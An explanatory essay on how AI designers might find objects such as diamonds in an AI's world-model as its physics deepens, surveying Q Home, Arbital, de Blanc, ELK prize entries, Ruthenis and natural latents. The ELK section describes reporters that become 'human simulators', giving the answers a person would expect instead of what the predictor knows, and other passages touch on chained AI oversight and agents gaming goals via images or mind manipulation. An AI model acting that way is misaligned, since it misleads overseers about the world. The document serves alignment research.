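A model can also describe continuous things in a format that isn't continuous. Q Home quotes a counterexample from a prize competition on the SmartVault problem, in which a predictor stores its model of the world as sentences. "The duck is behind the reeds" and "the duck is not behind the reeds" differ by one short word but describe very different scenes. A designer might require a format that changes smoothly over time, but according to the competition's write-up, the properties used to enforce smoothness can themselves jump when the world changes smoothly. Q Home thinks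 the principle in the April post could be used to prove that these properties can't jump in this way, "unless something really weird is going on", but the post doesn't contain the proof.

### What quantum mechanics costs the argument

Q Home admits that picturing atoms as little ducks works less well in quantum mechanics, and adds that those aspects of physics feel less "real" and matter less for defining objects.

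None of the three patterns from the duck example fully holds in quantum physics. An electron and its antiparticle can annihilate each other and leave only light, so particles needn't persist. On the standard account, an electron in an atom has no definite path. And the quantum state of two particles is a function of six coordinates, three for each, so it isn't defined on three-dimensional space.

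Physics does give some reason to set this aside for ducks, because continuous paths are an excellent approximation for them, though a hopeless one for electrons in atoms. A body of mass m can't have both an exact position and an exact velocity. The product of the two uncertainties is at least ħ/(2m), where ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If a one-kilogram duck's position is known to within a billionth of a metre, its velocity must be uncertain by only about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ metres per second. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, the minimum is nearly 600 kilometres per second.

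That defence is better than saying quantum mechanics feels less real. Q Home counts atomic theory as support because it resembles the basic patterns, and discounts quantum mechanics because it doesn't. If strangeness alone makes a theory irrelevant, no theory could count against the argument.

The literal version of the conclusion is the hardest to defend. If reality contains objects to the extent that our deepest model resembles basic sensory patterns, then the discovery of quantum mechanics made ducks less real. The weaker version still holds, but only for models of a certain depth. People keep ducks in their world-model partly because they learned about ducks first. An AI that wrote its whole model in quantum terms might predict everything a duck does without any part of the model resembling a duck. A designer could forbid such models, but that would rule out the most accurate physics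 there is. Q Home later proposed keeping an ordered series of models and looking for objects in the simpler ones.

### The camera's screen

In February 2025, Q Home drafted a first, informal procedure from the argument and asked others to find its flaws. In its example, a camera films a room full of animals, and the designers want an AI to pursue goals about the animals rather than their images. Q Home assumes that the AI models the world as objects interacting in space and time. The designers list properties, P, of the animals in the video, such as continuous movement, relative speeds and sizes. The AI then searches for the best world-model that contains objects with similar properties. Ideally, it finds clouds of atoms that move as the animals in the video do.

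But it might find a model that contains only the camera's screen. The patches of pixels also move continuously and have the right speeds and sizes. They fit the list better than the animals do, since the designers got the list from the patches. An AI that settled on this model would pursue goals about pixels, like the agent that holds a photograph of a strawberry up to its own lens.

Q Home answers that the world contains many things with the properties in P that never appear on the camera, so the AI should look for the world-model with the most P-variables, meaning variables with those properties. Suppose the room holds eight animals and the camera can see five of them. A model of the screen has five P-variables, one for each patch that shows an animal. A model of the room has 13, because it includes the eight animals and also the five patches, since the screen is part of the world too.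 The AI should therefore choose the model of the room.

A model could inflate the count, though, by including a million invisible ducks that circle behind a wall and affect nothing. Penalising long models barely helps, because a short loop can generate all the ducks, and specifying the number one million takes only about 20 bits. Q Home noted that without some limit on complexity a model could contain any number of any objects, but left open what the limit should be. The post adds that the AI must not introduce useless P-variables, and suggests measuring something like the density of P-variables, meaning how many of them contribute to a particular situation.

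These repairs weaken the answer to the screen problem. A mouse that never appears on camera, and never affects anything that does, is as useless for predicting the frames as an invisible duck, so if the AI leaves out useless variables, it leaves out the mouse. It may also leave out the five patches, because they follow from the positions of the animals and the camera. It still has reason to include unseen animals that wander out of view and come back, but a model benefits from tracking those anyway, for the same reason it benefits from permanence.

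A more sophisticated wrong model also becomes possible, in which the camera records only the middle of an enormous flat screen, and patches drift off one edge and later return. This model can have as many P-variables as the room has animals, and it may predict almost as well as the correct model if the camera never moves. Moving the camera would help tell the two apart, because near and far animals would then shift by different amounts. The flat model's bad predictions would then be the evidence against it, and the count of P-variables would add little.

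### A world made of balls

To illustrate the method, Q Home described a three-dimensional video game seen through the eyes of a character who can push things. Everything solid in the game is made of coloured balls the size of tennis balls, some far heavier than others. A force holds the balls together, they obey Newton's laws, and objects can break. Light consists of particles that leave a sun and bounce off surfaces. The game also feeds the character's coordinates into a pseudorandom number generator and uses its output to make balls swap places. The player cares about pushing boxes to a certain location.

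The game has roughly five levels: the flat image on the screen, structures such as boxes, single balls, waves of light and single particles of light. Q Home thinks an AI should be able to work out that the boxes are what matters, because the character, through its normal activities, can control them much more easily than it can control single balls or fast-moving light.

The swaps make this a harder case than the ducks. Suppose each step the character takes replaces 1% of the balls in a box. After 100 steps, about 37% of the original balls are left, and after 500 steps, fewer than 1%. The box is still where the player pushed it, so it can't be a particular set of balls, and a search for a cloud of balls that travel together would lose it. Real ducks are a little like this, since they replace their atoms as they eat and breathe. The AI has to find a form that lasts while its material changes,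 which is harder to specify than continuous motion.

If the swaps were rare, counting P-variables would favour the wrong level, because a box of 1,000 balls counts as one continuously moving thing while the balls count as 1,000. Q Home chooses boxes because the character can control them, a reason that concerns action rather than the number of P-variables.

### Atoms, cells and the choice of properties

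A commenter on the February post raised a similar problem for the real world, saying that the AI will sometimes assign the chosen properties to atoms, quantum fields or individual cells. For example, atoms could be said to "want" to obey the laws of physics and to "believe" their local state. Q Home replied that the idea had nothing to do with modelling desires and beliefs. That answers the example, but the problem remains for the properties Q Home did choose, since a living cell also persists for a while, moves continuously and has a place in space.

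Adding sizes to the list wouldn't help exclude cells, because the designers take the list from the video, where a duck may be 40 pixels wide, and a physical duck has no width in pixels. Ratios of sizes don't carry over either, because a duckling near the camera can look bigger than a duck far away. A list strict enough to exclude cells and atoms may therefore fit only the images, not the physical ducks. The designers could write a better list if they worked out how the camera turns ducks into images, but then they wouldn't need the AI to discover that.

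Speed raises a similar difficulty. Another commenter remarked that "staying in a single spot" should mean moving with the Earth. A chair that stands still in an office orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second. Q Home agreed that the properties should refer to relative speeds or something like them, and that the problem needed analysis.

The commenter who brought up atoms also thought that the method left too much of the hard work to the people who specify the properties, and wanted the environment to do more of it. Q Home answered that the method was meant to produce a model in which people could easily define the difference between real strawberries, pictures of strawberries and things that sometimes go with strawberries, and not to teach an AI morals. This narrower aim does reduce the work, but Q Home assumes that the method would produce such a model, which is the point in doubt.

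Similar objections came up in April, when Q Home proposed that an AI should form its concepts in a language that lets people measure how complex each concept is. A commenter, TsviBT, said that designing such a language while keeping the AI useful was almost a restatement of the whole alignment problem. Q Home more or less agreed, but pointed out that the post also says to base the language on how easily people can comprehend or influence a variable.

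Charlie Steiner objected that there is no single scale of complexity. How simple something is depends on the language used to describe it, so an AI might do something that is simple in its own terms but complicated in human ones. In the example of the two ducks, a language with words for r₁ and r₂ can describe a duck's position in one word but needs a formula for the halfway point. With words for c and d instead, the halfway point takes one word and a duck's position takes a formula (r₁ = c + d/2). Q Home replied that there may be many scales, but people and the AI can share any of them, so designers can pick one that starts with properties that are definitely easy for humans and gradually relax it. This is a fair reply if the AI has to think in the language its designers chose, but it doesn't help with an AI that has already developed its own.

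### Simple things without universal concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has championed, also predicts that people will be able to find familiar objects in an AI's model, but for a different reason. It holds that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. If so, a capable AI would have a concept of diamond close to the human one, though its designers would still have to find it. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) follows this approach. The first step is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to interpret AI systems reliably. The next is to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's search towards it.

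Q Home thinks that the things human concepts refer to have relatively simple definitions, even if no other kind of mind uses those concepts. Q Home argues that people couldn't have come to care about something too hard for them to comprehend or influence, and that when they start to care about something harder, they do so because it resembles something easier. For example, people care about real strawberries because the idea of a real strawberry is similar to the idea of how strawberries look and taste. So an AI's designers could look for variables that behave in ways humans find simple, and wouldn't need the AI to start with human concepts.

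A commenter, Davidmanheim, offered food as a counterexample, since people sought out and improved delicious food for millennia without understanding food chemistry or the brain. Q Home answered that a thing counts as easy to comprehend if it behaves simply most of the time. In that sense, a caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms that makes up his spear because he knows what spears do. This is convincing for spears, but it makes the principle less useful for finding them in an AI's model, because a designer who knows only how spears behave still needs a way to get from that behaviour to the right atoms.

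The claims differ in what they cover and in what evidence would count against them.

| Claim | What it covers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People reuse small patterns | human theories | successful theories that people built from other pieces |
| Any good learner reuses small patterns | all accurate predictors | an accurate predictor whose deep model has nothing like permanence or continuity |
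| Natural abstraction hypothesis | a wide variety of minds and learning systems | capable systems that settle on different everyday concepts |
| What people care about has a simple definition | human concepts only | an everyday concept that no manageable set of properties picks out |

Wentworth's approach applies more directly to the systems that engineers train today, because it starts with whatever concepts the AI has learned. Q Home acknowledges that it's unclear how to apply the reuse idea to neural networks. A video predictor consists of millions or billions of numerical weights, and somebody would have to find the variables among them before a designer could check those variables for continuity.

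## Keeping track of an object as the model's physics deepens

Even if somebody found the variable that stands for a chair in a robot's model, they might lose it when the model improved. A model of solid bodies can have one variable for the chair, with a position and a weight. A model of atoms replaces it with more than 10²⁶ variables, none of which stands for the chair. In quantum field theory, even the atoms are patterns in more basic fields that fill all of space.

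A diamond goes through the same changes, and most of the new doubtful cases in the table would make no sense one row higher.

| What the model is built from | What a diamond is in this model | A new doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Solid bodies | a hard, clear stone | a good glass imitation |
| Atoms | carbon atoms, each bound to four others | atoms at the surface, which have fewer carbon neighbours |
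| Nuclei and electrons | nuclei with six protons that share electrons with four others like them | carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon |
| Quantum fields | a lasting pattern in several fields | a state with no definite number of atoms |

Arbital distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that designers could have. They might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since quarks could be made of something undiscovered. Or they might know the physics but not how the agent's model represents it.

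### An agent that can only believe in atoms

Arbital illustrates the first kind with a variant of AIXI called AIXI-atomic. While AIXI considers every program, AIXI-atomic considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, roughly as physicists pictured them in 1900. Its designers also fix in advance how a simulated universe determines what the webcam records. These restrictions make the goal easy to write down. For each action, the agent counts the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms in every hypothesis, averages the counts weighted by each hypothesis's probability, and picks the action with the highest average.

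The trouble starts when the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, which no ordinary universe of classical atoms would produce. But a computer built from classical atoms can simulate quantum physics. So the simplest hypothesis left is that an enormous computer of this kind simulates a quantum world and controls the webcam based on the simulation.

This agent could predict its webcam's images very well. But it would regard a diamond on the table in front of it as numbers in the giant computer's memory, which don't count as diamond because they contain no carbon atoms. It would try to make diamonds in the outer universe, where it believes the computer is. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would actually do.

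Arbital also describes the failure as a matter of what the agent cares about. An agent that gives probability zero to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such universes but values them all equally. In both cases, nothing that happens in a quark universe can make one action better than another.

Nobody could build AIXI-atomic, but it shows a danger in the obvious way to make a model readable, which is to allow only hypotheses in a format people understand. If the format can't describe the real world directly but can describe a computer, the agent may model the real world as a simulation running on that computer. The designers' rule for finding diamonds wouldn't work on diamonds represented inside the simulation.

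### Translating a goal into a new model

A sensible agent that discovered nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and lists it as an open problem. The agent has to work out what each thing it cares about corresponds to in the new model and settle the doubtful cases, which is partly a question of values. Arbital compares one such case, carbon-14, to chimpanzees. Once people understand minds as collections of parts, they have to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of the parts, and they can't settle that with facts about brains.

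The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its model. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may have lost track of them when it lost track of the diamonds.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc gives a way to translate an agent's utility function from an old model to a new one when both are very small. Each model has a finite list of hidden states. A table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's utility function U is defined on the states of its old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted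 by those probabilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to stand in for the other:

T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ for every action x, and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Read from right to left, the first formula translates a new state into the old model, predicts the action's effect there, and translates the result back. The procedure also applies both conditions with the models swapped. It measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise, in bits, from using the approximate probabilities in place of the true ones. It then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

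In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map the search found in ten runs sends each end to the same end of the old corridor, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

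The map is much worse in the middle of the corridor. If the agent stands on the third of the five squares and steps right, it will be on the fourth, but translating into the old model and back gives the fourth square a probability of only 36% and the fifth square 50%. The goal is still preserved because the agent's sensors distinguish the end of the corridor from the other squares. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would have a utility of 1 and the new third square about 0.5, which is a reasonable compromise but not obviously correct.

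Relying on the sensors is also a weakness. Suppose the old model has only two states, "strawberry" and "empty table", each of which always produces its own picture. The new model adds a third state, in which a photograph of a strawberry covers the lens. If φ gives this state a probability p of being the old "strawberry", the mismatch in pictures is −log₂ p bits, which is zero only when p = 1. So this part of the procedure favours counting the photograph as a strawberry. Differences in how the states respond to actions might favour a different match, but an agent that had never thought about photographs has no old state for them.

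De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The corridor needs two maps with 20 entries each, while a room described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. De Blanc recommends finding out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### Searching for a diamond by its structure

Arbital's other suggestions would make the new model easier to search, reducing the reliance on a translation. The hypothesis language might describe the world as objects with causes and with categories arranged by similarity. The hope is that the simplest accurate hypothesis in that language would already include diamond in a long list of categories that people know how to read.

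The programmers would still have to recognise the category. Arbital suggests describing its structure in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's names for things. To find carbon atoms, for example, the programmers could search for things that consist of six of one smaller thing (electrons) near six of a second (protons) and six of a third (neutrons), and that bind to four similar things in a tetrahedron. They could repeat the search whenever the model changes, as long as they can guess roughly how the new model will represent atoms.

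Taken literally, this description excludes doubtful cases such as carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. If a carbon atom counts only when it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, about 95% of the atoms inside a natural diamond qualify (0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95). An agent that maximised the count might go to great lengths to purify diamonds that were already good. Arbital proposes that the agent ask its programmers about cases like this when the possible meanings lead to different plans.

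The third suggestion is a map with several levels. An engineer thinks about an aeroplane's wings when working on lift, about atoms when working on the alloy, and hardly ever about every atom in a wing. An agent with such a map could learn nuclear physics and keep its entry for diamonds, just as people learned about atoms and kept their concept of a duck. Arbital reports that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even with unlimited computing power. It suggests starting with two levels and something as simple as half adders, circuits that add two binary digits. The agent would have to fill in the lower level only where needed and learn from evidence how the levels connect.

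### A series of models

Q Home's April 2025 post proposes a way to build the levels. It develops the idea that people make deep models out of simple patterns, and starts from the claim that by default people care only about things they could easily comprehend or control. If so, designers can order variables by how hard they are to comprehend or control, and look for diamonds among the easier ones.

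To measure how easy something is to comprehend, Q Home would choose a few properties of things people see. For example, a green ball is easy to follow if it moves continuously, doesn't change direction abruptly, isn't too fast and doesn't have countless separate parts. Variables with the most of these properties form a class V₁, those with slightly fewer form V₂, and so on. Q Home would order actions the same way. A variable is easy to control if it changes along with a simple action, such as pushing.

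Q Home applies this to five things connected with diamonds: images of diamonds, the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds, single atoms inside them, single photons bouncing off them, and quantum entanglements between their atoms and other objects. People are most likely to care about the images or the clouds. They are less likely to care about single atoms because atoms are so small, even less likely to care about single photons because photons are so fast, and least likely to care about entanglements.

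The post compares the search to a trick for cheating at video games. A player who wants unlimited lives can find where the game stores the life count without understanding its code, using a program that lists every number in the game's memory. The player loses a life and discards every number that didn't go down, gains a life and discards every number that didn't go up, then waits and discards every number that changed. If each step keeps a tenth of the irrelevant numbers, six steps reduce a million of them to about one.

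Q Home adds that the player often ends up with at least two numbers, the real number of lives and the number displayed on the screen. This is the same problem as with the strawberry and its image, and filtering can't solve it while the two numbers always change together. The diamond example has this problem too, since images and clouds of atoms tie for first place. A player can tell the two numbers apart by overwriting one of them and seeing whether the game continues past the point where it should have ended.

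Once the variables are ordered, an AI would first find the best world-model it could make from V₁ variables, then a better-predicting one that also uses V₂ variables, then one that adds V₃, and so on. Whatever remains after the last comprehensible class counts as noise. Designers would still want the AI to predict the noise, because it might add up to a catastrophe, but they wouldn't need to find anything in it.

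Each time the model changes, the object in the old model has to be matched to something in the new one. A first model might treat a diamond as a point with a position, a second as a rigid body with facets, and a later one as a cloud of atoms. The point corresponds to the centre of the rigid body, and the rigid body corresponds to the cloud that keeps its shape and moves with it. Each of these matches is easier than going straight from a point to 10²² atoms, but mistakes accumulate. If each match has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 20 in a row are all right is 82%.

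The plan also depends on the order having no large gaps. Q Home expects none, because people came to care about harder things through their resemblance to easier ones. That argument is about human values, though, and the models that best predict a camera's frames may not form a similarly continuous series.

### What counts as easy

Charlie Steiner's objection that complexity depends on the language used to describe something applies to the order of the variables. When complexity is measured by program length, the standard reply is that if two general-purpose languages can each run an interpreter for the other, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of anything in the two languages differ by at most some constant, c. But the order of two variables can still reverse when their lengths differ by less than 2c. If an interpreter takes 100,000 bits and everyday concepts take a few thousand, this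 limit doesn't rule out any reordering of everyday concepts.

Q Home's measure isn't program length, so it avoids this calculation, but somebody still has to decide how much each property matters. In the post's examples, a chair is easier to comprehend than a fly because it is bigger and slower. A train is too big and too fast, but it runs on a track and has no brain, so it is harder to comprehend than a dog in some respects and easier in others. People may therefore not rank objects in a single order either, though a rough order might be enough for finding chairs and diamonds.

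Steiner's second objection concerns control. Q Home wanted an AI asked to make cars pink to use paint, not to arrange water droplets in the air so that the cars look pink. Steiner replied that paint is a sophisticated product, and that an agent starting from nothing might find it easier to manipulate people's minds than to recreate the industry that supplies paint. And if ease of control depends on what is available, the agent will switch to holograms when they become easy to make.

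Q Home answered that how hard a technology is to comprehend and how many resources it takes are separate questions, and that designers can limit resources directly. If a technology is as hard to comprehend as manipulating a mind, the AI should either not build it or keep its complicated parts from affecting people. This approach relies mostly on comprehension, which is probably wise. Nobody could control single atoms until 1989, when researchers at IBM began to move them one at a time, and that didn't change what people meant by a diamond.

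### Whether the series assumes its own solution

In Q Home's scheme, a simple AI that people can check oversees a slightly more complex one, which oversees the next, up to an AI that knows things people don't. The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) suspected a "shell game" and asked how the simple AI could judge the plans of an AI whose knowledge it lacks.

Q Home replied with the example of an AI tasked with protecting a diamond. The simpler AI treats the diamond as a basic object, and the more complex one models the world as clouds of atoms. The principle lets designers automatically find which cloud corresponds to the diamond. They can then tell which of the complex AI's plans would preserve the diamond, without having to follow the rest of the AI's reasoning. Similarly, a patient who knows no medicine can understand a doctor's warning that something is about to kill them,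 even if they can't understand what it is.

The answer explains how a simple overseer could be useful, but it depends on finding the right cloud. Q Home acknowledged that, out of context, this step just restates the ontology identification problem, but pointed to the ordering of variables as the reason to think it solvable. The ordering makes the proposal more specific than a restatement, because somebody could test it by building two neighbouring models of a simple world and checking whether the matching works. The post does not describe such a test.

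Benson-Tilsen also thinks that an AI able to kill everyone would have to do a lot of novel thinking, so goals need to survive changes of ontology that no person has made. Q Home's series stops at the limit of what people can comprehend. Its last AI is supposed to have at least human-level intelligence, but Q Home grants that it can't be arbitrarily smarter than people. So even if the scheme worked, it would keep diamonds findable by avoiding the deepest models, and it wouldn't help anyone who had to find a diamond in one of those.

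### What the Kolmogorov structure function measures

Gietelink Oldenziel's suggestion, the Kolmogorov structure function, looks well suited to a series of models because it asks for the best model at each level of complexity. For data x, such as a video stored as a string of bits, it is

h_x(k) = min { log₂ |S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ k }

where S is a finite set of strings, |S| is the number of strings in it, and K(S) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the set. The set acts as the model, and log₂ |S| is the length of the index that picks out x.

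For example, let x be a random-looking string of 1,000 bits, of which 200 are ones. If the model can use only a few bits, the best set is all strings of that length, and h_x is 1,000. With a few more bits, the model can specify that there are 200 ones, and h_x falls to about 717. This drop reflects the one real regularity in the data, and each extra bit of model after that only records another bit of the string's random detail.

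Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that, for any data and any limit k, minimising the total length of the two parts selects the best explanations among the models within the limit. It would be convenient if a video of a diamond had one drop where the model starts to include solid bodies and another where it starts to include atoms.

There is little reason to expect those drops. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, proves that the function is flat for every string that has little information in common with the halting sequence, the uncomputable list of which programs eventually stop. When the function is flat, a very simple set already gives a total length close to the minimum. For example, if the shortest program for the video has n bits and finishes within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the video belongs to the set of everything that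 programs of at most n bits can print in that time. Describing this set takes little more than n and the time limit, and picking out the video takes about n bits, so the total is close to the minimum. Yet the model is only an instruction to run all those programs, and it contains nothing about diamonds, atoms or anything else in the video.

Epstein concludes that two-part codes need limits on which models they allow. Q Home, who had objected that the function ignores the internal structure of programs, came to a similar view. If the models were restricted to a class such as arrangements of moving bodies, the function could be a reasonable way to decide how many bodies to use. The restriction would then make the objects findable, and the designers would have to get it from somewhere other than the function.

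### Sudden changes

The Alignment Research Center collected further objections to proposals of this type when it offered prizes for solutions to its SmartVault problem, in which a reporter has to answer whether a diamond is still in its vault. One entrant, Sam Marks, suggested penalising reporters whose answers jump. The center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the idea with a thief who steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt is twice as fast. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames. A reporter that describes what happened answers every time that the diamond is gone. A human simulator, which gives the answer a person would give after watching the video, answers that the diamond is gone for the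 first nine attempts and that it is safe on the tenth.

The difficulty is defining a small change in the world. A predictor that stores its model as sentences, as in the example of the duck and the reeds, has no useful way to measure how small a change is. Even in a smoother format, small changes can have large effects. A slight increase in a ball's momentum can carry it over a ridge instead of letting it roll back, so its position a few seconds later is very different.

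Q Home's hope of ruling out such jumps in all but very strange situations looks mistaken as a general claim, because a ball near a ridge isn't strange. But the ball is a smaller problem for the series of models than for Marks's penalty. The penalty compares one attempt with another, while Q Home recognises objects by the continuity of a single thing's movement from moment to moment. The ball moves along an unbroken path whichever side of the ridge it ends up on.

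Another set of entries came closer to Q Home's series. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed training a sequence of predictors, each a little more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each. Training would reward reporters for differing only slightly from their predecessors. The first predictor is simple, so an honest reporter for it should be simple too, and staying honest might then require a smaller change than becoming dishonest. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

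The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different method of prediction. In the Game of Life, the grid world with gliders, one method might work cell by cell and another might track the gliders, and there may be nothing halfway between them. A predictor could still move gradually from one to the other by averaging their forecasts and slowly giving the new method more weight. But the reporter can't change gradually, because an honest reporter needs a complete translation of the new method even when that method has a weight of only 1%. If that translation takes 6 million bits and a human simulator takes 5 million (invented figures), training adds the simulator because it is the smaller change. The resulting reporter is honest about whatever the predictor works out with the old method and gives the answers people would expect about the rest.

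A predictor might need its own translation between cells and gliders, for instance to simulate one region in more detail, and the reporter could reuse that translation. The Alignment Research Center considered this and replied that, in a bad case, the predictor would do better to use the same bits to improve the new method. This is another worst-case argument, so it doesn't establish how often training would go this way.

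Idealising the learner doesn't prevent such breaks. *What program structures enable efficient induction?* points out that in Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, the shortest program that fits the next observation may look nothing like the current one, and asks for programs that a learner could modify piece by piece. Human physics had some intermediate steps. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom kept electrons on definite orbits but let them jump between orbits, and the quantum mechanics of the 1920s then dropped the orbits. Q Home says that the principle could be used to force neighbouring predictors to be similar, but hasn't shown how, or how much accuracy would be lost.

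### Attempts to build readable models

Some researchers would rather produce a readable model than translate an unreadable one. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes developing a process, perhaps a neural network, that outputs a world-model in symbols people can read. The process would compress a large amount of data as far as possible, with length measured in an ordinary programming language such as Python.

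Python may be a bad language for physics, so the process might construct a better one. Ruthenis argues that people could still learn it. Every definition adds to the total number of bits, so the process would define the new language in as few bits as possible. A neural network would take many bits because each of its millions of weights counts towards the total. If the world has a simple layered structure, the shortest way to define the language should be a chain of short definitions, each using only earlier ones. A reader could pick any term, follow its definition back to plain Python, and then work forwards. Ruthenis compares the remaining work to understanding a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook.

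One commenter thought the plan needed a major revolution in program induction (learning programs from data), or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answered that tools from other fields might make the problem much easier, and estimated three to five years.

In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, Ruthenis considers objects whose parts change. A glider moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. A harder problem is that knowing what something does gives almost no information about what to look for one level down. A device that adds two binary digits, for example, can consist of transistors or streams of water. Ruthenis suggests ranking the possibilities using knowledge of what usually occurs together. A dog that is here now will probably be here a moment later, and it probably has four legs. The learner would try different ways of looking at new data, starting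 with the likeliest, until it found something familiar. Ruthenis had not yet turned this into a formal method.

Some working systems do something related on a smaller scale. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) describes a three-step cycle in which the system learns to predict any part of its data from any other part, extracts simple intermediate structures by using the predictor to work out what would follow from a change, and integrates these structures into the model. This resembles a series of models in which each provides the vocabulary for the next. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) write their world-models as programs and direct an agent's exploration towards errors in the model's ontology. Such an agent looks for evidence that its model contains the wrong kinds of things, whereas AIXI-atomic would explain that evidence away.

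The assumption that good compression produces separate, recognisable parts is doubtful, though. Kehrenberg (2025), in *An introduction to modular induction and some attempts to solve it*, tried to design a procedure that would find such parts, starting with the easy case of unchanging patterns in the Game of Life. Storing each repeated pattern once and pointing to it wherever it occurs probably works there, but it fails for oak trees because no two have the same arrangement of atoms.

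Kehrenberg's next version stores a prototype P for each concept and, for each instance Iᵢ, the shortest program that turns the prototype into the instance. The cost of a concept is

K(P) + Σ [K(Iᵢ | P) + cᵢ]

where K(Iᵢ | P) is the length of that program and cᵢ covers details such as the instance's location. The cheapest solution turns out to have one concept, the entire world, with one instance. Several programs can always be merged into one that is about as short or shorter, so dividing the world into oaks and apples never saves anything. That is a problem for Ruthenis's argument too, because the shortest description in Python might also be one tangled program.

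Kehrenberg then limited the length of each concept's program but let it use simpler concepts, as the idea of an aeroplane uses the idea of lift. This prevents a single concept from directly describing the whole world. But several small programs can together form an interpreter, which runs any program given to it as input, and that input can be long enough to describe the whole world. Limiting the input as well would make it impossible to describe anything complicated that doesn't divide into parts. Kehrenberg left the problem unsolved, even for a static world without quantum physics, but suspected that the answer might be to discard uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything.

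## Objects as the shared cause of many observations

If a learner should discard uninteresting detail, as Kehrenberg suspected, it needs a way to decide which details are interesting. One option is to keep whatever several observations have in common. Photographs of a chair from the front and back share hardly any pixel values, but they aren't independent. If the chair is red and 90 centimetres tall in one, it is in the other too. The photographs agree because they show the same chair. Two research programmes use this kind of agreement to find objects. John Wentworth and David Lorell define a type of latent variable by the information that different parts of the data share. The Alignment Research Center instead looks inside a predictor for the reason two sensor readings tend to occur together.

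### Latents that other models must have

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* starts with an example in which Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Someone who has seen Alice's picture needs to remember only the green lines to predict Bob's. Each picture shows the green lines, and once someone knows them, the purple lines in one picture give no more information about the other.

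Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a definition. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the data, such as the two pictures. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they share. Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ contains no information found in only one part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

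Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, and each model's latents satisfy mediation, but the latents may otherwise be completely different, like those of the two rolling-ball models, which differed by a rotation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob has, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

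To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Bob's latent has some value b. Given b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because each is Alice's latent. Two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies. So Alice's latent has only one possible value for each b, which makes it a function of Bob's.

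To prove the converse, note that Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

In the two-ball example, dividing the observations in a suitable way gives a reason to prefer separate balls, which accuracy alone did not. Suppose a pair of cameras watches only the red ball's track. Both show the red ball's position, s₁, so s₁ is a natural latent over their frames. A model with the rotated latents u and v predicts the same frames, so by the theorem s₁ must be a function of u and v, and in fact s₁ = (u + v)/√2. A pair of cameras on the blue ball's track would pick out s₂ in the same way. Neither u nor v is a natural latent over either pair's frames, because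 a camera that sees only one ball can't reveal a mixture of both positions.

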